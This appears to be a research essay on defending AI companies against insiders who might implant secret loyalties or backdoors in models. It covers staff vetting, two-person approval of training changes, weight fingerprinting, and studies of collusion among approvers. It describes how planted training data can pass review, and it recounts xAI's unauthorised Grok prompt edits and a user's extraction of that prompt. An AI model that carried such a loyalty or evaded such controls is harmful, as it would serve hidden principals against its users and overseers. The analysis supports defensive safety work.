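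An article on the psychology of spying, published by the CIA, names three things that lead a person to espionage: a vulnerable or disordered personality, a life crisis and an opportunity. An interviewer might detect the first, but the crisis and the opportunity may arrive years later, which is partly why continuous vetting and aftercare exist. In Herbig's 2008 report, 57 of 173 spies had gone through a divorce, a death, a new relationship or another upheaval in the six to eight months before they first tried to spy. In the 2017 data, 68 people, a third of the total, reportedly had trouble with debt. Both counts may be low because the public records are incomplete. Plenty of loyal employees also go through upheavals or fall into debt, and without knowing how many, nobody can say how much either raises the risk.

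Some of the classic warning signs have become rare among spies. Of the 37 people in the 2008 report who began spying after 1989, one was known to have used illegal drugs, 8% abused alcohol and none had a gambling addiction. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, which covers 148 cases up to 1998, found that spies who were stopped before they passed any secrets were more likely to abuse drink or drugs than those who succeeded. Vetting for these habits may therefore work best on the spies who are easiest to catch anyway.

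Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers and his wife, Gwendolyn, and directed him to find a job with access to secrets. He became an analyst at the US State Department, obtained a Top Secret clearance, and spied with her for about 30 years. Myers came from a wealthy family and took no money from Cuba. A search for debts would have found nothing, though vetters could have discovered the couple's illegal trips to Cuba.

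Continuous vetting has had successes too. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and did not pass a routine polygraph test in October 1995. Herbig recounts that the result led investigators to put him under surveillance and examine his travel and finances, and the authorities arrested him in November 1996. The polygraph is a weak test, but it worked here because investigators treated the result as a reason to look for better evidence. Even so, Nicholson had more than two years to sell secrets, including the names of CIA trainees he had taught.

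He was far from the slowest to be caught. Of the 209 people in the 2017 data, 117 spied for at least a year, and 56 of those for five years or more. The share who lasted five years fell from 37% in the earliest group to 18% in the latest, which Herbig finds heartening. The fall may be partly due to when the data ends, because nobody who began in 2012 could have been counted as a five-year spy by 2015. A delay of a year or two would matter even more with an implanted loyalty. A late arrest still stops a spy from doing more damage with further documents, but a saboteur may have finished the job once the company releases the altered model.

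### Linwei Ding and vetting at AI companies

A recent case at Google also involved ties that formed after hiring. Google hired Linwei Ding, a software engineer and Chinese national, in 2019, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives the rest of the chronology. From about May 2022 to April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account on Google's cloud service. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was founding his own Chinese AI company and acting as its chief executive. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the documents to his own computer. A jury in San Francisco convicted him in January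 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

A background check when Google hired Ding in 2019 could not have found a job discussion from 2022. It could have found his nationality, but he presumably shared that with many engineers who stole nothing. Monitoring after he was hired could have found much more, including about a year of copying and two undisclosed connections with other companies, but Google's controls still did not stop him from taking the documents.

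Asking staff to declare outside jobs and foreign contacts helps only if somebody verifies the answers. Benjamin Bishop, a US military contractor, had to declare his foreign contacts to keep his security clearance. He falsified the form to hide an affair with a Chinese student to whom he was passing secrets.

Ding stole documents about chips and data-centre software, and he was not charged with changing a model. An implanted loyalty would probably be harder to spot than theft by monitoring conduct, because editing training data is usually part of an engineer's job, while a large upload to a personal account is suspicious in itself.

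There is little public evidence about how AI companies vet their staff. Banerjee and Aarne say that secure AI development requires insider-threat programmes, access controls and tamper-proof logs. They consider such defences significantly underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives will produce the necessary investment. They also note that a detailed security framework exists for preventing the theft of model weights, but not for preventing tampering. A company that has followed the existing guidance may therefore have thought more about employees who might steal a model than about those who might alter one.

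The US government has set more explicit requirements for its own agencies. After Chelsea Manning leaked thousands of classified documents in 2010, it ordered them to take steps to prevent and detect insider threats. For AI developers, Banerjee and Aarne recommend voluntary standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, exercises in which intelligence agencies test companies' defences, and a centre where developers and security agencies would share information about threats. The centre could be the most useful of these for vetting, because a security agency may already know that an applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer, which a company would struggle to discover.

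### Nationality, privacy and the cost of turning people away

The evidence linking foreign ties to spying is real but easy to misuse. The Foreign Service Journal (2005) cites a finding that 17% of Americans who spied against their country between 1947 and 2001 were naturalised citizens, compared with 3.8% of the general population in the 2000 census. Foreign ties have become more common among spies. Of the 37 in Herbig's 2008 report who began spying after 1989, 35% were naturalised and 58% had relatives or close friends abroad.

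Vetters, though, need to know how spies differ from other people with access, so the general population is a poor comparison. Fischer reports that spies were substantially more likely than cleared staff in general to have foreign relatives. At least 39% of the spies had such relatives, as did 70% of those recruited by a foreign intelligence service. But in most cases the relative played no part in the recruitment, and usually lived in or came from a friendly country.

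Foreign ties are even less useful for picking out one person. If a third of an AI company's 2,000 employees had close relatives abroad, and the company knew its one offender was among them, it would still have more than 650 suspects. Treating them all as suspects would also give hundreds of loyal specialists a reason to leave. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, argues that the benefits of measures against espionage should exceed their costs. A rule against hiring foreign nationals would probably fail that test at a company that recruits researchers worldwide, and it would not stop an employee working for a domestic principal.

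Strict vetting can also shut out people an employer needs. The Foreign Service Journal reports that the CIA continues to have difficulty recruiting Americans from immigrant backgrounds, many of whom fail the clearance process. It cites a former officer who said that two-thirds of all applicants put forward for clearance fail. Polygraph tests may also be unfair to some groups. The National Research Council found evidence that truthful people who belong to stigmatised groups, or who are already under suspicion, may react to a polygraph as examiners expect liars to.

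Continuous vetting also requires an employer to keep looking into its employees' finances, relationships and computer use. The Council warned that agencies using the polygraph invite credible claims that they infringe civil liberties for too little security benefit. Executives at an AI company who can read vetting files could also use that information to discredit an employee who was about to report them. Monitoring what people do to training data and models is less intrusive than monitoring their private lives, and more relevant to this offence.

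### The founder and the loyal lieutenant

Most vetting looks for reasons somebody might turn against the employer, such as a foreign government's influence, a debt or a grievance. A founder who wants the company's models to serve them personally may have none of these. Founders are often rich, and it is normal for them to want strong control over the company's products. Personality tests would not help much either. Martin and Mercer report that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with only a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour, which is of little use for vetting when offenders are so rare.

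A trusted deputy who carries out the work may look even safer. Fischer's data include 25 spies whom family or friends had recruited. Of these, 15 acted at least partly to please somebody and 14 at least partly for money, but only one had a grievance, compared with more than a third of the volunteers. The numbers are small, but they suggest that personal loyalty can draw people into serious crimes without the resentment that vetters look for. A vetter would probably see an engineer who has followed the same boss through two companies as a stable employee with an excellent reference.

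An engineer working for the chief executive would also not have to find a buyer, a step that exposes many spies. Heuer, writing for the US Defense Security Service, found that about 75% of cleared Americans arrested for espionage over two decades had volunteered or been recruited by a friend who had. Volunteers often look for a buyer by contacting an embassy that the FBI is watching. In Fischer's data, almost 40% of volunteers were caught before they could pass anything on, compared with 7% of recruited spies. The engineer and the chief executive can also meet in the office without anyone wondering why.

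The security staff who vet a company's employees normally answer to its executives. A chief executive might exempt a friend from a check or order an unusually thorough one on a critic. In Martin and Mercer's terms, this is a weakness in the foundations, and better screening of ordinary employees would not fix it.

A board could instead hire an outside firm to vet the executives and the head of security, and have it report to directors who do not work for the company. That would remove the conflict of interest, though the firm would still find few of the usual signs. A government that buys the models could insist on doing the vetting itself, but this would offer little protection if the principal held power in that government.

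### What a company can gain from vetting

Vetting may deter people it would fail to catch. Martin and Mercer write that deterrence works on both outsiders thinking of joining and insiders thinking of acting, by making them feel likely to be detected. The National Research Council thought the polygraph probably deterred some offences and drew out some admissions, because people believe in it whether or not it works. But the Council also warned that overconfidence in a screening test could lead an organisation to relax its other precautions. Deterrence is probably strongest for a junior engineer with a career to lose, and weakest for an executive who knows how little the checks can reveal.

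A company can improve the odds considerably by reducing the number of people it needs to vet closely. If only 50 of its 2,000 employees can make a training change, and one of those 50 is an offender, the test from the earlier example flags about eight innocent people, and each flagged person has about a 9% chance of being the offender. A company can investigate eight or nine people properly and discreetly, but not 320. Martin and Mercer note that employees tend to accumulate access because nobody cancels their old permissions when they change jobs, so a first step is to cancel them. The company should restrict who can alter the data and the model more tightly than who can look at them, since every colleague who can look is a potential witness.

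Vetting also leaves records that may be useful later. A list of declared outside jobs proves little when an employee fills it in, but an investigator can later compare it with bank transfers, travel and the log of that employee's training changes. The records could also help the model's auditors, because black-box audits worked somewhat better when the auditor already had the right principal in mind. If Google had suspected Ding of tampering with a model, the auditors could have started by testing for loyalty to the two Chinese companies. They would not need a vetting file to test for loyalty to the chief executive.

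## What does a two-person rule on training changes catch?

Even a company that vets its staff well will have people, perhaps 50, who can change its models, and any of them might turn disloyal after joining. A two-person rule stops them from making a training change alone. A saboteur then has to recruit or deceive a second person, or change the model in a way the rule does not cover.

### How the rule works

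An engineer who wants to change the training submits a proposal stating exactly what will be added, removed or altered, and why. A second person must review the proposal and approve or reject it. The computers that run the training accept only approved changes, so an engineer who skips the review cannot start the job. Many companies have a policy requiring approval, but a policy alone does not stop someone who ignores it.

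The system also records every proposal, decision and training job in a log that nobody, including the system's administrators, can edit. Banerjee and Aarne suggest keeping the training data in write-once storage, which lets a computer add data but never alter existing data. The same hardware would suit the log.

Finally, the system computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each approved file. Anyone who hashes an identical copy gets the same short string of characters, while changing one word of a dataset or one weight of a model produces a completely different string. Constructing a different file with the same hash should be practically impossible.

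Suppose an engineer wants to improve a model's answers to questions about public procurement, and proposes adding 400 example conversations to a fine-tuning dataset of 50,000. The proposal contains the conversations, their origin, the reason for adding them, and the dataset's fingerprint before and after the change. A colleague reads the reason and a sample of the conversations, and approves the proposal. When the engineer launches the training job, the system computes the dataset's fingerprint again. If the engineer has added another 20 conversations since the approval, the new fingerprint doesn't match the approved one and the job does not start. If the fingerprints match, the job runs and the system records the fingerprint of the resulting weights. Two people then have to approve the release. The servers that run the model for customers check their copy of the weights against the approved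 fingerprint before loading it and at intervals afterwards.

If someone discovered a year later that the model favoured one contractor, an investigator could trace this chain back from the server to the training job, the dataset, the 400 conversations and the two people who approved them.

But suppose the 20 conversations were among the 400 from the start. Every fingerprint matches and the log is complete, because the company has released exactly the model its staff approved. If the approver read 40 of the 400 conversations at random, there is about an 88% chance that they read at least one of the planted ones, but they still had to notice something wrong with it.

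The chain also has a gap during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne see promise in training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly, arriving at the same weights from the same data. A company could instead store the weights, data and settings at every step, but they expect this would need far too much storage to be practical at present. Until one of these methods works, the company has to rely on access controls to protect a run in progress.

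### Where the approvals would go

Banerjee and Aarne want multi-party authorization when somebody modifies a training dataset or updates the filters that remove suspicious data, and when the company releases a model. They include filters because an insider who weakened one could let bad data through while the dataset's own records showed nothing wrong. For a release, they also want an independent check that the deployed model matches the approved one, and a log of who approved it, what tests it went through and how it was supposed to behave. A written statement of the intended behaviour would help an investigation by making it hard for the people involved to claim afterwards that the company had wanted the model to favour somebody.

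Outside suppliers provide some of the data, and approval inside the company is weak evidence that nobody tampered with it before it arrived. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny for this data, and research into records that suppliers could use to prove who had handled it.

Davidson and colleagues put more weight on separation of duties, which divides development so that nobody controls all of it. In their example, one team writes the document that describes how the model should behave. A second team writes general-purpose code for turning such documents into training data, a third uses that code to produce the data for this model, and a fourth does the training. A member of any one team would find it much harder to implant a loyalty than someone who could influence every stage. Davidson and colleagues want different human teams to keep control of different stages even after AI can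 do all the work.

A two-person rule and separation of duties each cover a gap in the other. Under a two-person rule alone, the same two engineers could approve each other's work from the first dataset to the release, while separation of duties alone could leave one person in each team whose work nobody checks. If a company has both, plotters must get something past a second person in every team they need.

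Davidson and colleagues also recommend that several people review all the code used in development. They reason that a sophisticated, well-hidden loyalty may need very specific code, which a reviewer could recognise, although they accept that two people might conspire to write and approve it. They also recommend that the company fingerprint the weights immediately after training, store the fingerprint in several safe places and check the weights against it regularly. If there were only one copy of the fingerprint, someone could defeat the check by replacing both that copy and the model.

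These measures slow people down. Banerjee and Aarne think the lost productivity is a main reason companies have not adopted them, and call for research into versions that engineers would find less irritating. Davidson and colleagues mention another drawback: a court could order the company to hand over its logs. That may put off a company's lawyers, but it could help anyone trying to expose a plot.

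The rule also has to cover changes to itself. An administrator who can add approvers, or switch off enforcement for an urgent job, can in practice make training changes alone. So can a chief executive who can order the administrator to do either.

### What the companies have committed to

Anthropic has published the most detail. In *Frontier Model Security*, it announced that it was implementing two-party controls and suggested that governments could demand good security practices from the AI companies they buy from. In October 2024, on the page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the company listed the safeguards it planned for more dangerous models. These included multi-party authorization and mandatory code review on production code, so that no employee would have permanent, high-level access to the weights. Anyone who needed access would have to justify it, get another employee's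 approval and confirm the request on a hardware device, and the access would be temporary. By May 2025, two-party authorization for access to the weights was among the more than 100 security controls described in Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*. ASL-3 is the company's security standard for such models.

Those controls mainly address theft. A two-party rule on access to weights stops one person from copying the model and makes it harder to replace the model secretly. But an engineer who edits fine-tuning data doesn't need access to the weights. Anthropic also narrowed the standard in May 2025. Earlier versions had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revised version excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state has compromised, according to Anthropic's summary of the change. These exclusions cover most of the people who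 might implant a loyalty. Anthropic may still take measures against them, but meeting the standard is no evidence that it could stop them.

The think tank RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) also focuses on theft. It defines five security levels, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Banerjee and Aarne point out that there is no equivalent framework for tampering. Google DeepMind drew on RAND's levels for its Frontier Safety Framework, again to protect weights from theft. A company could therefore reach a high level on RAND's scale even if one person could change its training data alone.

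Anthropic's more recent goals address the problem more directly. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated on 19 October 2026, sets a target of 1 January 2027 for the company to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. One stated purpose of this "eyes on everything" state is to ensure that insiders have not manipulated training. The records would provide the log that a two-person rule needs, and searching them might catch a change that nobody submitted for approval. Records do not block changes by themselves, so they would have to work alongside an approval system.

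Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs really come from a specific set of weights. A file's fingerprint shows only that the right weights are in storage, whereas the prototype checks the answers that customers receive. The company's *Previous goals* gives the reason for the project, which is that very sophisticated attackers might one day modify its models after training, including to make them serve the attackers' own goals. While building the prototype, the company began cryptographically signing all the internal traffic that carries its models' text. The signatures have caught one fault so far, which was harmless and so rare that catching it is a good sign. However, the prototype would pass a model whose loyalty was already in the approved weights.

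OpenAI tests research improvements before a core training run to see what they do to the model. A company can run tests like these whether or not a second person has to approve the change. Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its roadmap and gives the full version to its board and all its full-time employees. Unlike outside readers, those employees can compare the promised controls with what their colleagues do.

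### Two unapproved changes at xAI

Banerjee and Aarne mention in passing that an attacker might replace a system prompt. In 2025 employees at xAI twice changed Grok's prompt without proper approval.

In February 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok 3 had an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to eWeek, one user had asked Grok who the biggest spreader of disinformation on X was and told it to print all its instructions. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

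Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) says they reportedly missed it during the review before a larger update. Both statements could be true if the reviewers passed a bundle of changes without reading every line. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could change the prompt without a review, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*.

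The second change went live on 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Grok began answering questions on unrelated subjects, such as business software, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement, which called the change unauthorised and admitted that somebody had circumvented its review process for prompts. xAI did not say who had made the change or how it had got past review. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to stop employees modifying the prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

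These were different failures. In February, by xAI's account, reviewers had a chance to stop the change and missed it. A stricter two-person rule would have helped only if it had also made them read more carefully. In May, the review did not take place, or at least did not count. A rule enforced by the computer system might have stopped that change outright, partly because a second person would have had to be awake at 3:15 in the morning to approve it.

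In both cases, people outside the company noticed quickly. Babuschkin took the February episode as evidence that the system worked, because xAI lets users see the prompts. He has a point, although The Decoder points out that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this was to keep the prompt from appearing in answers by accident. Publishing the prompts on GitHub is more reliable, provided that somebody checks that the published text matches the one Grok uses.

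An implanted loyalty would rarely be so easy to spot. Both changes were short, plain-English instructions that conspicuously altered Grok's answers, and anyone on X could see the results. If someone fine-tunes the same preference into the model, users have no instruction to extract. For example, reading the published prompts would not have settled whether anyone intended Grok 4 to consult Musk's views, as it did two months later.

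### Can the approver tell what a change does?

A two-person rule guarantees that a second person had the opportunity to object to a change, but not that they understood it well enough to do so. The best evidence on how well reviewers understand changes comes from ordinary software.

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. Nobody found all seven, and the average was between two and three. More experienced reviewers were not reliably better. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more flaws that did not exist, which suggests that some were just quicker to report a problem.

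The instructions reviewers receive seem to strongly affect what they catch. *Less Is More* (Braz and colleagues, 2022), an experiment with 150 participants, found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Giving them a security checklist as well brought no significant further improvement. An AI company could adapt the instruction at no cost by telling approvers to consider whom a training change might benefit as well as whether it improves the model.

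I would not expect approvers at an AI company to do as well as the 2013 reviewers, though.

Those developers knew that their job was to find security flaws, and the flaws were ordinary mistakes that nobody had disguised. They were also reading code, and a program's behavior follows from its text. Training data is much harder to judge by reading. Even a fully informed AI reviewer failed in the Phantom Transfer experiment. Banerjee and Aarne also cite Inductive Backdoors, in which a model learned both a trigger and the harmful response although neither needed to appear in the training data. An approver could read every example in such a dataset and find no reason to reject it.

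Even when the text has been disguised, approvers can ask where the data came from, why this engineer is supplying it, and why the dataset needs to change a week before release. In the procurement example, a colleague who saw nothing odd in the 400 conversations might still wonder why a researcher from an unrelated project had written them.

AI-written code also makes the approver's job harder. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, the person who proposes a change may not have read all of it, and the approver has more to read in the same working day. The company should count whoever instructed an AI agent as the author of the code it writes. If the system lists the agent as the author instead, the engineer who instructed it could approve the code and satisfy the two-person rule alone.

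AI can also help with the reviewing, and it doesn't get bored. Anthropic ran one such check over a representative sample of its later-stage training data and rewards, looking for conflicts with the document that describes Claude's intended character. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so the company stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat on a sample of training data flagged nothing. There may have been nothing to find, but the stated aim was to look for serious inconsistencies that Claude itself could detect, so the results are weak evidence about data disguised well enough to fool Claude.

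### The chance of stopping a plot

A simple formula shows how these considerations combine. Let c be the chance that an honest approver catches any one malicious change, m the number of changes the plot needs, and s the chance that the approver is in the plot. The chance P that the approver catches at least one change is then:

P = (1 − s)[1 − (1 − c)^m]

An honest approver misses one change with probability 1 − c and all m changes with probability (1 − c)^m, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − c)^m. This is multiplied by 1 − s, the probability that the approver is honest, because an approver who belongs to the plot catches nothing.

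If c is 0.2, m is 5 and s is 0.1, an honest approver has a 67% chance of catching something, and P is about 60%. If c is only 0.05, P falls to about 20%. In the table, s stays at 0.1, and one value of c is close to the share of flaws that the 2013 reviewers found.

| Chance of catching one change (c) | Plot needs 1 change | Plot needs 5 changes | Plot needs 10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5% | 20.4% | 36.1% |
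| 0.2 | 18.0% | 60.5% | 80.3% |
| 0.33 | 29.7% | 77.8% | 88.4% |

These values of c and s are illustrations, as nobody has measured them for training changes at an AI company. The table does show how much depends on m. An approver who misses four changes out of five is a poor defence against a plot that needs one change and a fairly good one against a plot that needs ten. Separation of duties and approvals at several stages help partly by making m larger. But P can never exceed 1 − s, or 90% here, because the formula assumes that one approver handles every change. If the company picked a new approver at random each time, with the same 10% chance that each belonged to the plot, P for ten changes at c = 0.2 would rise from 80% to 86%. (The chance is much worse if the author can choose the approver, or if the approver defers to the author.)

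The formula is also too optimistic because it assumes that each change gives the approver an independent chance to catch a plot. Five changes in the same plot are likely to resemble each other, so an approver who misses the first will probably miss the fifth for the same reason.

Suppose that a quarter of approvers know what to look for and catch 80% of malicious changes, while the other three-quarters catch none. The average is still 20%, so c looks the same as before. But a plot that needs five changes gets past every approver in the second group. P becomes 0.9 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.2^5), which is about 22%, compared with 60% when the chances were independent. Adding more changes hardly raises P, because the approvers who know what to look for have almost certainly caught one of the first five, and the others never catch any.

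Replacing the approver each time would help in this example, but only because some approvers know more than others. Approvers who have had the same training or use the same AI reviewer may share the blind spot. A company can do more by giving them different evidence. One approver might read the data, another might train a small test model on it and examine its behavior, and a third might check where the data came from. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check each other's work. A developer could likewise use another company's model to review its training changes, so that a flaw in its own model would not affect both the work and the review.

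Catching a bad change also doesn't necessarily expose a plot. An approver who rejects 20 strange conversations may assume that the engineer made a mistake, and the engineer can agree and apologise. xAI treated the February change as a well-meant error. "People make mistakes", Babuschkin wrote, according to eWeek, and he may well have been right. A rejection can help expose a plot only if somebody then looks at the same engineer's earlier changes, and the log has to have kept them.

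A company could measure c itself. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known malicious samples to see whether the data filters catch them, and a company could test its approvers the same way, using harmless changes that it removes before training. Davidson and colleagues go further and want a designated team to try to insert a secret loyalty under realistic conditions. If a company planted 50 test changes over a year and its approvers caught ten, it could estimate c at about 20%, give or take 11 percentage points. It should use several kinds of change and record which approvers missed each one, since an average alone would hide a blind spot that all the approvers share.

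## When does the second person fail to act as a check?

An approver's honesty and attention depend on the circumstances, although the approval formula treats both as fixed. Someone who would never start a plot may join one when a colleague suggests it. An honest approver may defer to the boss, or barely read a change because someone else is also checking it. Even when an approver objects, a person with emergency powers may be able to overrule them.

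### Approvers who join the plot

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, tested whether people would lie together for money. In each pair of participants, the first player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second player saw that number, then rolled a die in private and reported a number too. If the reported numbers matched, each player received that many euros; otherwise neither got anything. Twenty pairs played 20 rounds each.

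Honest players would have matched in about 17% of rounds, but the pairs reported a match in 81.5%. People who played both roles alone reported a match in 55%, so many of them cheated too, but less than the pairs did. Half of the second players claimed a match in every round. In five pairs the first player reported a six every time, and all five of their partners always claimed a match, compared with five of the other 15 second players. Weisel and Shalvi think the second players took the run of sixes as an invitation to lie.

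The second player is in a similar position to an approver, because the lie earns nothing unless they go along with it. When Weisel and Shalvi paid the second player a fixed €1 a round, matches fell from 16.3 to 8.3 out of 20 rounds. That is still more than twice the honest rate, even though the second player no longer gained anything by lying. An AI company that pays both the engineer and the approver a bonus when a model launches on time creates a shared interest like the one in the main experiment.

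Later research casts some doubt on how much the pay arrangement matters. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, combined the results of 34 papers with 10,923 participants. Whether partners earned the same amount from a lie made no clear difference to how much they lied. Larger rewards led to more lying, whereas Weisel and Shalvi had found no effect from doubling the payments. As in Weisel and Shalvi's study, people lied more when their partners lied. Lying also increased as a game went on, which is a reason not to let the same two people approve each other's work for years.

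Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested a two-person rule with 192 participants. A client could offer a bribe to an official, who could accept or reject it. An official who accepted could then do the client a favour that harmed outsiders, or keep the money and do nothing. In some groups, two officials had to make these decisions together. If they disagreed twice, they could chat online for a minute. If they still disagreed, the deal failed, so either official could veto it.

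With one official, 25% of possible deals succeeded. With two officials, 42% succeeded when the officials split the bribe and 47% when each received the full amount. If the two had each independently agreed to a quarter of the deals, only about 6% would have succeeded.

Schikora's explanation is that pairs were better at working out which choice earned more in the long run. An official who kept the bribe and did nothing made a quick profit, but gave the client less reason to offer another bribe. Some of the lone officials who blocked deals may therefore have been cheating the client, which is not a good reason to trust them over pairs to guard a training run.

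Conversation between the officials may also have contributed. In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) ran a similar game in which some pairs of officials could chat for 30 seconds before deciding. Individual officials accepted about half of the bribes whether or not they could chat. But the two officials in a pair both accepted 41% of the time when they could chat, and 25% when they couldn't. 25% is the rate we would expect if each official accepted half of the bribes independently of the other. The study is weak evidence because it was a student's seminar project that paid participants in snacks, but its results fit the other experiments.

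Horten contrasts Schikora's result with an experiment by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2018), which people sometimes cite as support for the two-person rule. In that experiment, two people on the briber's side had to agree without talking to each other, and they faced a single official. Bribes fell when the same people played repeatedly, but not when they played once. The experiment is therefore better evidence for making two employees sign off on a payment than for making two officials approve a permit.

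None of these percentages measures how often an approver at an AI company would join a plot. Leib and colleagues deliberately covered only games in which nobody could be caught or punished, while an approver is named in a permanent log and could go to prison. People also lied less in field studies than in laboratories, and less when their lies hurt third parties. Finally, the experimenters gave every player a partner, whereas a real plotter has to find one, and anyone who refuses could report the plot.

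In other ways, the games understate the risk of collusion. A foreign state can offer an engineer far more than €6, and larger rewards increased lying in the combined studies. Having an accomplice may also make a crime easier to contemplate. In *Easier Together* (Verbel, 2024), participants were more willing to take a bribe, which needs a second person's cooperation, than to embezzle alone, although the two games had equivalent outcomes.

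Multiplying each person's chance of being corrupt is therefore the wrong way to calculate the chance that both are. In the approval formula, s is probably much lower for a stranger from another department than for a friend who shares the author's bonus and has approved their work for three years.

Insiders do conspire in practice. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite a crime database in which conspiracies of insiders accounted for about 10% of the cases. In 1998 a group at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which may have been enough for a bomb. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold such material, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

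The check can also fail when the second person is coerced. Northern Bank in Northern Ireland had a vault that only two managers together could open. In 2004 thieves took the families of two managers hostage, forced the managers to help, and stole £26 million. Better vetting would not have prevented this, because both managers were presumably loyal to the bank. Keeping the thieves from finding out in advance which two managers they needed might have helped.

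### Deference and trust built up over years

An approver may let a change through because of who proposed it. If a junior engineer reviews a change by the head of the training team, the head probably knows more about the subject and may influence the engineer's next promotion. Deferring is usually sensible, because the senior person is usually right and hardly ever a saboteur. But a senior person leading a plot would get the same benefit of the doubt.

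Liking someone can weaken the check just as rank can. Bunn and Sagan warn managers about the "halo effect", which leads people to assume that a well-liked employee is also trustworthy.

The xz Utils case shows how a newcomer can earn this kind of trust. xz Utils is a small, free file-compression program that is maintained by volunteers and included on many Linux computers. A contributor who used the name Jia Tan did useful work on the project for more than two years, and its overstretched maintainer gradually gave them authority to accept changes and publish new versions. In early 2024 Jia Tan published versions with a hidden backdoor that could have given an attacker control of a very large number of servers.

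Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who did not work on xz Utils, found the backdoor that March. He was testing other software when he noticed that logging in to a machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to xz Utils and published a warning before the altered versions had reached most of the systems that use the program.

By then Jia Tan could publish a version without anyone else's approval, so a rule requiring a second person's approval would have been an obstacle. But the natural person to approve it was the maintainer, and Jia Tan's two years of good work gave the maintainer a reason to say yes. Freund had no opinion of Jia Tan and found the backdoor because he was curious about a delay. An AI company shouldn't count on similar luck, because an implanted loyalty need not slow a model down.

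### Checkers who rely on each other

Adding another checker may not fix the problem. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could make American nuclear plants less secure, although many experts wanted to add them after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Norman (2004) explains Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less*. First, the checks may share a weakness, as when a single accident cuts all three of an aircraft's hydraulic lines because they run through the same part of the fuselage. Second, people may shirk, checking less carefully when they know others have checked already or will check later. Third, people may overcompensate, taking more risks because they believe a safeguard will protect them. For instance, an engineer who expects the approver to catch bad data may spend less time looking at it.

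NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft without noticing the fault. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but a smaller group might have missed the switches too.

A military case shows more clearly how two people can each leave the check to the other. In 1994, two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq had to identify a pair of helicopters independently before attacking. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) reports that the second pilot did not have a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. They shot down the helicopters, which were American, and killed 26 people.

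The second pilot's reply was true but didn't answer the question that mattered. An approver who writes "looks fine" after checking only that a dataset has the right format could mislead a colleague in the same way. It would help if each person had to state on the approval form what they had and hadn't read.

Bunn and Sagan describe a similar misunderstanding between two offices of an American counterterrorism task force. Both knew that Nidal Hasan, an army major, had exchanged emails with a suspected terrorist. The San Diego and Washington offices each thought the other was monitoring his further messages, but neither was. Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009.

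#### How much shirking would it take?

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepted Sagan's warning but pointed out that nobody had published data on how strong these effects are. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn showed that the result changes completely if each additional guard instead lowers the others' chances proportionally. The chance that at least one guard succeeds follows the same formula as the chance of catching at least one malicious change, which gives these results.

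| Number of guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each extra guard reduces effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

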